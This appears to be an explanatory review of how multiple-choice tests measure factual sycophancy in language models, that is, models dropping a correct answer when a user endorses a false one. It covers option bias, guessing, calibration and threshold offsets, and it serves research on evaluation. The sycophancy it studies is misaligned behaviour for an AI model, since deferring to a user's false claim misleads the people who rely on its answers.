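# Telling knowledge from answer-option effects in multiple-choice tests of language models: neutral-margin filters and free-form checks

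## What a wrong multiple-choice answer can and cannot tell us

In research on large language models, sycophancy is a model's tendency to give answers that match a user's beliefs over true ones. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces this popular definition to Sharma and colleagues. To measure sycophancy on matters of fact, researchers often ask a multiple-choice question once plainly and once with a false claim added, and count how often the model answers wrongly.

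One such item is "What is the capital of Australia?", with the options (A) Canberra and (B) Sydney. A *neutral prompt* gives the question and the options without favouring either option, and ends with "Answer:" for the model to continue. A *pressure prompt* adds a statement that endorses the false option, such as "I am very sure it is Sydney." The endorsed false option is the *bait*. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) tested 56 models on items of this form with eight kinds of endorsement: a user's belief at four levels of certainty, a majority opinion, a random person's testimonial, an expert's claim and a bribe.

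Suppose a model answers Canberra to the neutral prompt and Sydney to the pressure prompt. The obvious explanation is that it knew the capital and gave way, but most multiple-choice tests record only the final choice, which doesn't show this directly. Occasionally a transcript does show what the model knew. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) prints a model's written reasoning on a similar item, in which a user from Erdenet claims that their city is the capital of Mongolia. In its reasoning, the model names Ulaanbaatar without hesitation, and it rejects the claim. If it had written the same reasoning and then agreed with the user, the transcript would have shown that it knew the capital and gave way.

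A second possibility is that the model never knew the capital, picked Canberra by luck the first time, and had only the user's remark to go on the second time. Models do get this fact wrong unprompted. In *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trying to work out where the Sydney Opera House is lists Australia's major cities and writes of "Sydney, which is the capital". It could mean the capital of New South Wales, which would be correct, but it then places the Opera House in "Petersham". Size is a poor guide here, since a half-billion-parameter model in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) correctly writes that the capital is Canberra, without any options to choose from.

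The format may instead have produced both answers. If the experimenter swaps the options between the two prompts and the model tends to pick option (A), it will choose Canberra and then Sydney, and the results will look just as if it had given in to the user. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a model scored 97.5% with the correct option first and 0.5% with it last.

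### From logits to probabilities

To see how a format can produce an answer, one has to look at how a model chooses. A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes one number for every token in its vocabulary, and this number is the token's *logit*. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If z_i is the logit of token i, then

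P(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The *log-probability* of a token is the natural logarithm of P(i). It is zero when the token is certain and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely.

Suppose that after "Answer:" the token "A" has a logit of 5 and "B" has a logit of 3. The gap of 2 makes "A" about 7.4 times as likely as "B", since exp(2) ≈ 7.4. If all other tokens together take up 20% of the probability, "A" gets about 0.70 and "B" about 0.10, with log-probabilities of −0.35 and −2.35. These also differ by 2, because both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels. Researchers can therefore measure a preference between two answers in logits and ignore all other tokens.

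When an answer has several tokens, the model assigns each token a log-probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. The log-probability of the whole answer is the sum of these values.

### Three ways to score the same item

In *letter scoring*, the prompt lists the options and the researcher compares the probabilities of "A" and "B". *PalmX 2025* (2025) prefers this method because the length of an option's text cannot distort a comparison between single letters. However, the model has to match each letter to the right option, and a bias toward a letter is counted as a preference for its option. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) describes the general problem: even when a label such as "B" stands for an answer, how likely the model is to write the label may not reflect how much it favours the answer.

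In *option-text scoring*, the researcher compares the probabilities of the words "Canberra" and "Sydney" rather than those of their option letters. The prompt usually omits the options, a format known as cloze, but *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) also describes a hybrid in which the model sees the options without letters. Scoring the text removes the effect of the letters, but the wording of the options can still distort the result. Each extra token lowers a sum of log-probabilities, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Common names also have an advantage whatever the question is, and "Sydney" is more common than "Canberra". *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) documents a preference of this kind across four sets of questions.

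To see how much the choice of correction can matter, suppose "Canberra" consists of two tokens with log-probabilities of −1.1 and −0.1, which sum to −1.2, and "Sydney" is one token with a log-probability of −0.9.

| Scoring rule | Canberra | Sydney | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over tokens | −1.2 | −0.9 | Sydney |
| Mean per token | −0.6 | −0.9 | Canberra |
| Sum divided by characters | −0.15 | −0.15 | tie |
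| Sum minus log-probability without the question (−12.0 and −9.5) | 10.8 | 8.6 | Canberra |

The rule in the last row, pointwise mutual information, measures how much the question raises the probability of each answer. The model is the same in every row.

In the remaining method, the model writes out its answer and the researcher reads it. The researcher can generate the text by taking the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding) or by drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities (sampling). For many commercial models, this is the only method outsiders can use. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), for example, scores open models by log-likelihood and closed ones by generated text, because the closed ones do not expose their probabilities. Generated text is also closer to what a user sees. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities badly misrepresented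 the answers that instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions) then wrote out. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more robust to changes in the prompt than first-token answers, except in one model whose first token already matched its text. However, a model that writes "Canberra" below a list containing Canberra still had the answer in its prompt, so reading generated text is not the same as asking the question without options.

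The same change to a model can appear to help under one scoring method and hurt under another. Abbas and colleagues compared small models before and after quantization, a compression that stores a model's numbers less precisely. For one model on one set of 2,000 items, 4-bit compression raised accuracy by 9.8 points under option-text scoring with the mean per token, and by an insignificant 0.8 points with the sum. Under letter scoring, it lowered accuracy by 13.6 points, or by 7.3 when averaged over both option orders. Across 64 such comparisons, the changes under text and letter scoring had a rank correlation of only 0.10, whereas noise alone would have lowered it only to about 0.77. Presenting the options in every cyclic order raised the correlation only to 0.13, so position preference cannot be the whole explanation. On a set of school science questions, four of the eight models did better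 with letter scoring than with text scoring, while three fell to chance with letters.

All eight models had fewer than two billion parameters, and large models handle letters better. But the argument behind the experiment also applies outside compression. A scoring error that stays the same in two conditions can shrink the difference between them, but as long as the scoring beats chance, only an error that changes between conditions can create or reverse a difference. A sycophancy test also compares two conditions, and there is good reason to worry that the error changes between them, because a user who writes "the answer is B" adds another B to the prompt. That may raise the letter's probability even if the model is not deferring to the user.

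### What "calibration" means

Discussions of these problems lean on the word "calibration", and writers use it for different things.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, define calibration in the standard sense: a model's predictions are calibrated when their probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If a calibrated model gives 80% to each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be right. Researchers summarise calibration in a single figure, the expected calibration error, by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models, of up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with visible lettered options, and that calibration improved with size.

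A model can be well calibrated and know almost nothing. For example, if it gives 55% probability to whichever option it chooses on every two-option item, and is right on 55% of them, it has no calibration error. Bad calibration may reflect a lean towards one answer. Abbas and colleagues trace their largest rise in calibration error, 0.154 for a 135-million-parameter model on yes/no questions, to a fall in its share of "Yes" answers from 58% to 19%. When they corrected for that shift alone, calibration error instead fell slightly, by 0.031, though the model could hardly tell true from false before or after.

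"Calibration" is also the name of a remedy for such leanings. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced *contextual calibration*, which estimates a model's bias by replacing the question with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". *LAMPO* (2024) gives the formula, which divides each answer's probability by the probability it received for the empty input. Suppose the model gives (A) 0.7 and (B) 0.3 for "N/A", then gives (A) Canberra 0.6 and (B) Sydney 0.4 for the Australian item. Division yields 0.86 and 1.33, or 39% and 61% after rescaling. The model chose Canberra, but the question had raised the probability of (B), Sydney, from 0.3 to 0.4. The method needs access to probabilities, and it assumes that an unbiased model would split evenly on an empty input. *LAMPO* disputes this assumption for answers such as "neutral", which suit an empty input.

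A looser use of "calibration" appears in the sycophancy literature. De Marez and colleagues use one of their filters so that knowledge is shown in the test format "rather than being inferred from LLMs' multiple-choice calibration", citing Kadavath and colleagues. This may mean only that researchers should check each item rather than rely on the general finding that models do well in this format. Readers can also take it to mean that a good multiple-choice score may come from calibration instead of knowledge, with "calibration" meaning any knack for picking the right option. Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 paper doesn't support that second reading, because it is about how well confidence matches success. *Option bias* is the clearer term when the worry is that a model prefers an option for its letter, position or wording.

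### Why the cause matters

Sycophancy also has broader meanings. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a definition that requires no factual error, and *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) notes a growing distinction between "substantive" sycophancy and a "social" kind, such as excessive praise, that need not change the model's underlying judgement. Tests like the Australian item concern what De Marez and colleagues call factual sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer to a verifiable question. These tests are meant to measure "the corruption of existing factual knowledge". *Corrupted knowledge* here means a true answer that the model could give under neutral conditions but does not give under pressure. The term describes behaviour, since a prompt does not change the model's parameters and the same model may answer Canberra again a minute later.

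It is harder to establish whether the model had any knowledge to corrupt. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, accept that nobody can verify from outside what a model has stored, so they count a fact as accessible if some equivalent prompt draws it out. Under this definition, further prompts can reclassify an apparent gap as accessible knowledge, but never the reverse. A test can therefore show that a model is able to produce "Canberra", but not that no prompt would draw it out.

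Separating the causes matters in practice because they seem to need different remedies. A model that lacks a fact needs to consult a source, be trained further or answer that it does not know, while a model that has the fact may need only a better prompt. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, tested this by instructing three models to be factual and precise. Depending on the model and setting, the instruction corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors that the models made despite having the knowledge, and between 0.8% and 3.2% of the errors from ignorance. In a follow-up, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) intervened on the models' internal activations, which reduced the first type of error by up to 22% and the second by less than 8%.

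This contrast is partly due to how the experimenters sorted the questions. The 2024 study counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave six correct answers out of six under an ordinary prompt, so there were correct answers for a good prompt to restore. The errors also did not come from a user endorsing a wrong answer to the question being asked.

Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) come closer to testing the effect of pressure in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*. They asked three models questions in six languages, then challenged the answers. They separated "true sycophancy", where the model changed an answer that was right at first, from "uninformed deference", where the first answer was wrong. A count of changed answers would combine the two. For Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset, 41% of all trials were uninformed deference and 23% were true sycophancy. For Qwen 2.5 7B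 on another, true sycophancy was more common, at 28% compared with 24%.

Their attempt to exploit it by choosing a prompt to suit each type of failure gained at most 0.39 percentage points over using the single best prompt throughout. That result weakens the case for tailoring prompts, but it is weaker evidence about ignorance than it might seem. Their basic measure counts changed answers, so a model improves on it by standing by an answer that was wrong from the start. Their challenges also named no particular wrong answer, and in 40–45% of the cases of uninformed deference the model moved to the correct option.

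In a test with a bait, the researcher needs some evidence that the model knows the answer before counting a failure as corruption. De Marez and colleagues use two filters. The *neutral-margin filter*, which they call the competence check, keeps an item only if the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the bait under the neutral prompt. The *free-form check*, which they call the knowledge check, keeps a question only if the model can also produce the right answer without seeing any options.

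## How models pick the right option without knowing the answer

A model that can't name Australia's capital may still choose Canberra over Sydney. It may guess, prefer that option's letter or wording, rule out Sydney, or pick up a cue in the options.

### Guessing

When a model knows nothing about a two-option item, its preference between the options doesn't depend on which one is correct, and over many such items it is right about half the time. With greedy decoding, it still picks the same option on every run, because it takes the one with the higher logit even if the gap is only 0.01. Repeating an identical prompt therefore doesn't show whether the model is guessing.

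Over a whole test, researchers can estimate how many answers were guesses. If a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses blindly among n options on the rest, its accuracy is

A = K + (1 − K)/n.

An accuracy of 80% on two-option items then means that K is 60% and that a quarter of the correct answers were lucky, though the formula doesn't identify which ones.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, use the same reasoning to compare formats. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without options. Rearranged, their measure of "exploitation" is

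E = A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k],

where A_MC is accuracy with k options and A_FT is accuracy in free text. The bracket is the score that a model would get by choosing correctly whatever it can answer in free text and guessing blindly on everything else.

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) provides data for this calculation. Chhikara asked nine models the same questions twice, once without answer options and once with the right answer shuffled among three false ones written by GPT-4o-mini. The questions came from SimpleQA (4,326 short and deliberately hard factual questions), FaVIQ (2,922 questions of medium difficulty) and TriviaQA (1,000 easier ones). The table applies the formula to two of the nine models.

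| Model and dataset | Without options | Expected with blind guessing | With options | E (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 35.1% | 51.4% | 73.4% | 22.1 |
| GPT-4o, FaVIQ | 56.2% | 67.2% | 81.4% | 14.2 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 89.7% | 92.2% | 95.6% | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, SimpleQA | 4.8% | 28.6% | 44.0% | 15.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, FaVIQ | 30.9% | 48.1% | 58.5% | 10.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 67.4% | 75.6% | 78.9% | 3.4 |

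On the hard questions, guessing explains less than half of GPT-4o's gain. Despite the measure's name, the rest could come from recognition rather than exploitation. People can recognise names they could not recall, and a model may do so too.

Seeing the options also led models to miss some questions they had answered correctly without them. Llama 3 8B answered about 207 SimpleQA questions correctly in its own words, then got 62 of them wrong when it saw the options. Some of the 207 may have been lucky, but a multiple-choice item is not always easier than the same question without options. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) describes multiple-choice accuracy as an upper bound on free-response accuracy, which can only hold for averages. In that paper, the average gap between the formats ranged from 11.0 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 21.3 for GPT-4o mini, and GPT-5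 had a gap of 32 points in Arabic. These raw gaps include the gain from guessing. Because the gap varies between models, the format can also change which model looks better. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that several models changed rank significantly when they had to answer without options.

### Letters and positions

A preference for a letter or a position adds a constant to one option's logit. Suppose the question alone puts Canberra's logit 0.3 above Sydney's, and the preference adds 1.5 to whichever option is at (A). With Canberra at (A), its logit is 1.8 higher than Sydney's, and it gets 86% of the two options' combined probability. With Sydney at (A) and Canberra at (B), Canberra's logit is 1.2 lower, and it gets 23%.

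If the right answers are spread evenly over the positions, this preference doesn't raise average accuracy, so it can't explain the excess in the table above, where Chhikara had shuffled the options. But it determines which items the model gets right, so it can mislead a researcher who treats each correct item as a known fact.

Corrections for such biases go back at least to *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021), which studied prompts that begin with a few solved examples. Models favoured answers that appeared often or near the end of the examples, as well as words that were common in their training text. The paper's remedy, the contextual calibration described earlier, estimates the bias once for the whole prompt, so it does not correct for bias that varies with the question.

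Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, called the preference for certain options "selection bias". They moved every correct answer to the same position, and accuracy rose or fell sharply depending on the position. They traced the bias mainly to the letters themselves, since models gave some letters more probability whatever text stood beside them. Their correction, PriDe, treats the observed probability of a letter as a product:

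P_observed(letter i) ∝ P_prior(letter i) × P_content(option i).

To estimate the prior, the researcher rotates the option texts through the letters on a small sample of questions, so that the content averages out. Dividing by this prior corrects the remaining questions without further rotation. Rotating the options of every question would cancel the bias more directly, but would take several runs per question.

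Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, describe another bias, which neither the letter nor the position explains alone. Their NonsenseQA dataset has 1,000 "questions" made of random words, each with four random-word options, one of them randomly marked as correct. Knowledge can't help with these questions, so accuracy should be 25%. With five solved examples in the prompt and lettered options, some of the 13 models scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40%.

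They could do this because Nowak and colleagues moved the correct answers to one position in the solved examples as well as in the test questions. A model that saw (C) as the answer five times could answer (C) again. Some models, such as GPT-OSS, wrote in their reasoning that they were following the earlier answers, while others, such as Qwen3-8B, followed the pattern without mentioning it. We can therefore infer little from the high scores about how models behave on a prompt without examples. But the scores show that a model can get nearly every item right on a test without any content, and that an estimate of its usual letter preference would not explain why.

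The proposed fix is to replace all the option letters with identical dashes and have the model write out the full text of its chosen option. A sentence-similarity model then matches this text to one of the listed options. On NonsenseQA, median accuracy fell by 12.5 to 52 points, depending on the model. Several models came close to chance, though some stayed at around 50%. On real benchmarks, accuracy varied about three times less between option orders after the change, but average accuracy fell slightly.

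### Common wording

Option-text scoring has a similar problem with wording, because different ways of writing the same answer compete for probability, as Holtzman and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition*. If the listed option is "the city of Canberra", a model that knows the answer may put most of its probability on the plain word "Canberra", which is not on the list. That leaves little for the listed string, and "Sydney" may score higher because it is a common string with fewer alternative wordings. Similarly, a model that knows nothing about the question will choose the true answer if it happens to be the more usual phrase.

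Their correction is a version of the pointwise mutual information rule described earlier. It divides the answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral phrase. This removes the general advantage of common phrases but not the associations between a question and an answer. For example, the word "Australia" makes "Sydney" more likely whether or not the question is about the capital.

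Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, measured how often the options affect a model's pick more than the question does. They scored each option with and without the question. The score without the question is the "choice-driven" part, and the change when the question is added is the "question-driven" part. They called a decision choice-sensitive if the choice-driven part contributed more than the question-driven part to the winner's lead over the runner-up. This was true of 20% to 40% of decisions when the prompt listed the options, and 50% to 60% when the model scored each option's text without the list. Dividing scores by length did not reduce these shares and sometimes raised them. Larger models were generally less choice-sensitive, most clearly when the prompt did not list the options.

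Cho and colleagues' measure does not fully support their conclusion that the options determine 20–60% of the models' selections independently of the question. If the winning option leads by 1.5 without the question and by 2.5 with it, the question added 1.0, so the decision counts as choice-sensitive. Yet the question's effect alone would have led to the same selection. Their correction ranks options by how much the question raises each one's log-probability, and normalises this shift because an option that was already likely has less room to rise. In their tests, the scores stayed stable when they altered the options.

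### Ruling out the other options

A model can also reach the right option by knowing that the others are wrong. If a question about Australia's capital offers Canberra, Sydney, Vienna and Lima, and all four have equal logits, each has a probability of 25%. If the model knows that Vienna and Lima are not in Australia, and this lowers their logits by 5, Canberra and Sydney each rise to almost 50%, but the ratio between them doesn't change. If the only options are Canberra and Sydney, a model that knows only that Sydney is not the capital will choose Canberra every time, even though it couldn't name the capital without seeing the options.

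A model may even pick the right option because the list leaves out the wrong answer it would otherwise give. When Chhikara asked a leading model who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, it named Geoffrey Hinton with 93% confidence. The right answer is Michio Sugeno. Suppose a model gives Hinton a probability of 0.40 on the open question, Sugeno 0.06, and three other researchers 0.02 each. If the options are Sugeno and those three, without Hinton, and the model simply rescales its probabilities, Sugeno gets 50% and the model picks him.

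In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), models solved the same problems by writing a program and by choosing from options. When the program's answer was far off, the model often gave the same wrong value in its multiple-choice response and then chose the nearest option. In some responses, the model stated that the value it had computed was not on the list.

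Models are still better at choosing the right answer than at producing it when the false options include their own errors. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, took poor answers that models had written without seeing any options and offered them as false options. The reasoning models (those trained to write out intermediate steps before answering) chose correctly 71–84% of the time. They may have done this by recognizing the right answer as much as by eliminating the wrong ones.

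Researchers can test for elimination by removing the right answer. Raman and colleagues did this in a quarter of their four-option questions by replacing the correct option with a statement that no other option was right. In the remaining questions they replaced a false option, which made the statement false. Models first reasoned about each question without the options, then again with them. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose the statement in 58% of the cases where it was correct and a false option in the other 42%, although it had already had a chance to work out its own answer. When it chose the statement, it was right 85% of the time, so it was not simply attracted to the unusual option. For most models, accuracy was 10 to 20 points lower than with the ordinary options.

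Multiple-choice scores were a good guide to free-text performance when models reasoned before seeing the options and then had to pick a letter immediately. But large models that could reason after seeing the options did significantly better on multiple choice than in free text. Reasoning models kept this advantage even when Raman and colleagues matched each free-text answer to the closest option. According to the 2026 conference summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, harder false options do not reliably remove the advantage, and a model's wrong choice is often a poor guide to its mistake. Likewise, a model that picks the bait Sydney may not have concluded that Sydney is the capital.

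### Cues in the options alone

The most direct test for cues in the options is to delete the question. In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 open models (4 to 72 billion parameters) only the options from six benchmarks and an instruction to select the correct answer. They left out chat models because they may refuse to answer when the question is missing. Qwen2-72B scored over 50% on four of the benchmarks. On HellaSwag, where models choose a plausible continuation of an everyday scene, InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% without the scene and 89.2% with it. In subjects such as algebra and logic, where the options look alike, all models scored close to chance.

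In such items, the true option has a higher probability than the false ones even before the model reads the question. Cao and colleagues tried to find out why. Shuffling the options barely changed the average score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, which went from 38.37% to 38.19%. They then kept each right answer and replaced the false options with false ones from other items in the same subject. If something in the right answers themselves led models to pick them, the models should still have picked them after this change. On MMLU, a benchmark of 57 academic and professional subjects, Qwen2-72B's score fell from 48.8% to 35.3%. This is still above the 25% expected by chance, so the right answers themselves explain part of the lead.

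Cao and colleagues attribute most of the rest to contamination, meaning that the training data had included test items and the models remembered which option belonged to which set. To test this, they trained Llama 3 8B on 15 subjects of CMMLU, a Chinese benchmark. Its options-only accuracy rose from 33.3% to 62.9% on those subjects, but only from 32.0% to 34.4% on 15 others.

This experiment shows that contamination can produce the effect, but not how much of the effect it produces in released models. In a parallel run on MMLU with Llama 2 7B, accuracy on the subjects outside the training set also rose, from 27.7% to 36.5%, which suggests that the model had learned some cues that carry over to new items. Test writers often make false options by altering one detail of the true one, so replacing the false options removes this pattern as well as breaking up a memorised set. Some cues can be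 detected without a language model. Raman and colleagues cite a finding by Turner and Kurzeja (2025) that a decision tree, a set of branching rules, reached almost 80% on the benchmark TruthfulQA without using the questions.

A model that picks the right option without seeing the question may still know the answer. A list of four Australian cities suggests a question about the capital, and a model that guesses the question can then use what it knows. Balepur (2026) compared reasoning models on full items and on options alone, and questions whether such strategies are shallow. Letting the models reason often raised accuracy on full items and raised options-only accuracy about half the time.

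As a remedy, Cao and colleagues remove items that models can answer from the options. They shuffle the options four times and flag an item if a model picks the right option at least twice. Average accuracy on HellaSwag was 22.8 points lower on the items that remained. In a trial with 5,000 contaminated and 5,000 clean items, the rule caught 84.7% of the contaminated ones, but 76.4% of the items it flagged were contaminated, which means it also flagged about 26% of the clean ones. A model guessing blindly among four options would be right at least twice in four tries 26% of the time, so the rule flags lucky guesses as contamination. Cao and colleagues then apply it with all the models in a pool, which gives each item many chances to be discarded.

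### Choices that the format forces or misreads

A model may choose an option that it would reject if the prompt allowed it to. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) gave models simple addition problems with two wrong answers and told them to respond only with A or B. GPT-4o solved all the problems when one option was correct. When neither was, it never said so or gave the right sum, and it did so only 0.9% of the time when warned that the answer might be missing. The same warning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate from 0.1% to 99%, so that model could tell that both options were wrong.

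Training had mixed effects. The base version of Qwen2-Math-7B objected in 99% of cases, and the version trained on human preferences in only 16%. For DeepSeekMath-7B, instruction tuning lowered the rate from 92% to 12%, and preference training raised it to 100%. These models date from 2024 or earlier. The results also depended heavily on the prompt. On one level of the additions, Llama 3.1 405B objected in 42.5% of cases with the original prompt and in 80% on average across six prompts. Asking for written reasoning also raised the rate considerably. The experiment isolates the pressure to choose something, which is present in every item that permits only A or B. If a model will pick one of two answers it can identify as wrong, its pick is weak evidence of any belief when it has no information about either answer.

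Researchers can also record a different answer from the one the model gave. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, had four people read 1,000 responses from eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and note the answer each one gave. They compared these notes with the results of three methods: taking the most probable first letter, searching for set phrases such as "The answer is", and using a language model trained to extract answers. The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, multiplied by 100.

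| Method | Free response | Written reasoning first | Fixed answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-letter probability | 74.7 | not applicable | 94.1 |
| Search for set phrases | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 |
| Extraction by an 8-billion-parameter model | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| Second human reader | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 |

In one example, a model explains that deserts are arid and correctly chooses (C), but its most probable first letter is (A). The reverse can also happen, so the method marks a model correct for its first letter when its written answer is wrong. Some responses also paired one option's letter with another option's text. When models reasoned first on a corrected version of MMLU, their average accuracy was 57.6% with the phrase search and 60.3% with the extraction model.

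For a sycophancy test, the drop from 94.1 to 74.7 matters most. First-letter probabilities are a fair guide when the prompt fixes the answer's format. But if a user's remark makes the model more likely to begin with a sentence of explanation, these probabilities may be less reliable under pressure than under the neutral prompt.

### What each correction leaves in place

| Correction | What it removes | What survives |
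|---|---|---|
| Formula for guessing | The expected gain from blind guesses in an average | Guesses on individual items |
| Contextual calibration | A lean that also appears on an empty input | Leanings that depend on the question, elimination |
| Division by the probability after a neutral phrase | The general advantage of common wording | Associations between the question and a false answer, elimination |
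| PriDe | The average preference for a letter or position | Wording, elimination, cues in the options |
| Dashes and full-text answers (Nowak and colleagues) | Distinct letters, and much of the copying from solved examples | Some position effects, wording, elimination, cues in the options |
| Question-shift score (Cho and colleagues) | The lead that an option has without the question | Guessing, elimination that uses the question |
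| Options-only pruning (Cao and colleagues) | Many items that models can answer without the question | Elimination that uses the question, and guesses on the remaining items |

Every method in the table except the formula for guessing changes either how the model chooses from a list or which lists the researcher keeps. A model that can rule out Sydney but cannot name Canberra passes all of them.

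### Why calibrated probabilities do not show recall

Good calibration on lettered options doesn't show that a model would give the right answer without them. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models are well calibrated on such options. If a model gives Canberra 95%, and its answers at that level are right 95% of the time, its choice is very unlikely to be a blind guess, but the probability still describes a choice among the listed options. In the award example, the model gives Sugeno 50%. It could be right on half of all such items, which would make it perfectly calibrated, and still name Hinton whenever someone asks the question without options.

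Chhikara's results show the same separation in a real model. GPT-4o could answer only 35% of SimpleQA questions without options, but it was almost perfectly calibrated on a multiple-choice version of them. Its expected calibration error was 0.450 without options and 0.037 with them. Chhikara used the confidence that models stated in words, whereas Kadavath and colleagues used option probabilities, but the same point applies. On the easier TriviaQA, however, GPT-4o's error rose slightly with options, from 0.071 to 0.083.

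Kadavath and colleagues also replaced one of the options with "none of the above", and both accuracy and calibration fell. A likely reason is that the ordinary format lets a model compare the options, whereas to choose "none of the above" it must judge whether the best of them is true. High confidence in Canberra over Sydney may therefore come from rating Sydney as unlikely, and that confidence may fall when the model can reject both.

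Calibration can even change while the answers stay the same. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, and that they could largely fix this by dividing all its logits by a single constant, the temperature. If Canberra's logit is 2 higher than Sydney's, Canberra gets 88% of their combined probability. Dividing the logits by 2 reduces the gap to 1 and Canberra's share to 73%. This doesn't change the ranking of the options on any item, so it doesn't change how much the model knows.

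Good calibration also doesn't hold everywhere. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that commercial models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, and underconfident on the easiest ones. This is a problem for a pressure test, because researchers most need to tell a guess from a known answer on hard questions.

Kadavath and colleagues treated the ability to answer as a separate quantity, which they called P(IK), for "I know". They trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The predictions were fairly good on familiar kinds of question but less well calibrated on new ones.

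## How models answer wrongly although they can tell true from false

Models also make the opposite error and answer wrongly although their own scores separate true from false. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found an extreme case in Qwen3-0.6B. They gave the model a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Of the 1,200 conclusions, 600 were true, meaning they followed from the premises. The other 600 were false, and each differed from a true one by a single edit, usually a reversed negation. The model answered YES every time, even when the researchers swapped the order of the two options, so it scored exactly 50%.

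The model's logits differed between true and false conclusions, even though its answers suggest that it can't do the task at all. The *YES–NO margin* is the logit of YES minus the logit of NO, and a model restricted to these two answers chooses YES whenever the margin is above zero. The margin was above zero on all 1,200 trials, but it was usually larger when the conclusion was true.

A standard measure of such a ranking is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 1 means every true item scores above every false one, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the order is completely reversed. The AUC of the model's margin was 0.887.

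### How a good ranking leads to bad answers

Suppose a model judges six statements about capitals and has these margins:

| Statement | Truth | Margin | Answer, threshold 0 | Answer, threshold 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | true | 3.4 | YES | YES |
| Ottawa is the capital of Canada | true | 3.1 | YES | YES |
| Istanbul is the capital of Turkey | false | 2.9 | YES | YES |
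| Ankara is the capital of Turkey | true | 2.7 | YES | YES |
| Toronto is the capital of Canada | false | 2.3 | YES | NO |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | false | 2.0 | YES | NO |

The true statement has the higher margin in eight of the nine possible pairs of a true and a false statement, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. But with a threshold of zero, the model answers YES to all six statements and gets only three right. With a threshold of 2.5, it gets five right. Changing the threshold doesn't affect the ranking or the AUC.

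A *threshold offset* is a constant shift that pushes a model's choices toward one answer even though its scores still rank true above false. Villuri and colleagues call it "miscalibration", a word that also has other meanings. They measure the offset by dividing the average margin by the standard deviation of all the margins, which gave 4.6 for the 0.6B model.

A short calculation shows how much damage this does. Suppose the margins of true and false items form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres d standard deviations apart. If Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x, then

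AUC = Φ(d/√2), and the best possible accuracy on a balanced test = Φ(d/2).

An AUC of 0.887 corresponds to a d of about 1.71, and to a best accuracy of 80%. Moving the two curves away from the threshold together gives the following results:

| Offset (standard deviations of all margins) | True items answered YES | False items answered NO | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 99% | 32% | 65% |
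| 2 | almost 100% | 4% | 52% |
| 4.6 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate sensitivity, measured by d′, from the criterion, which is the position of the threshold. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applied the theory to three language models over 168,000 trials and found that calibration metrics alone could not distinguish models that differed in sensitivity and bias.

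### Moving the threshold

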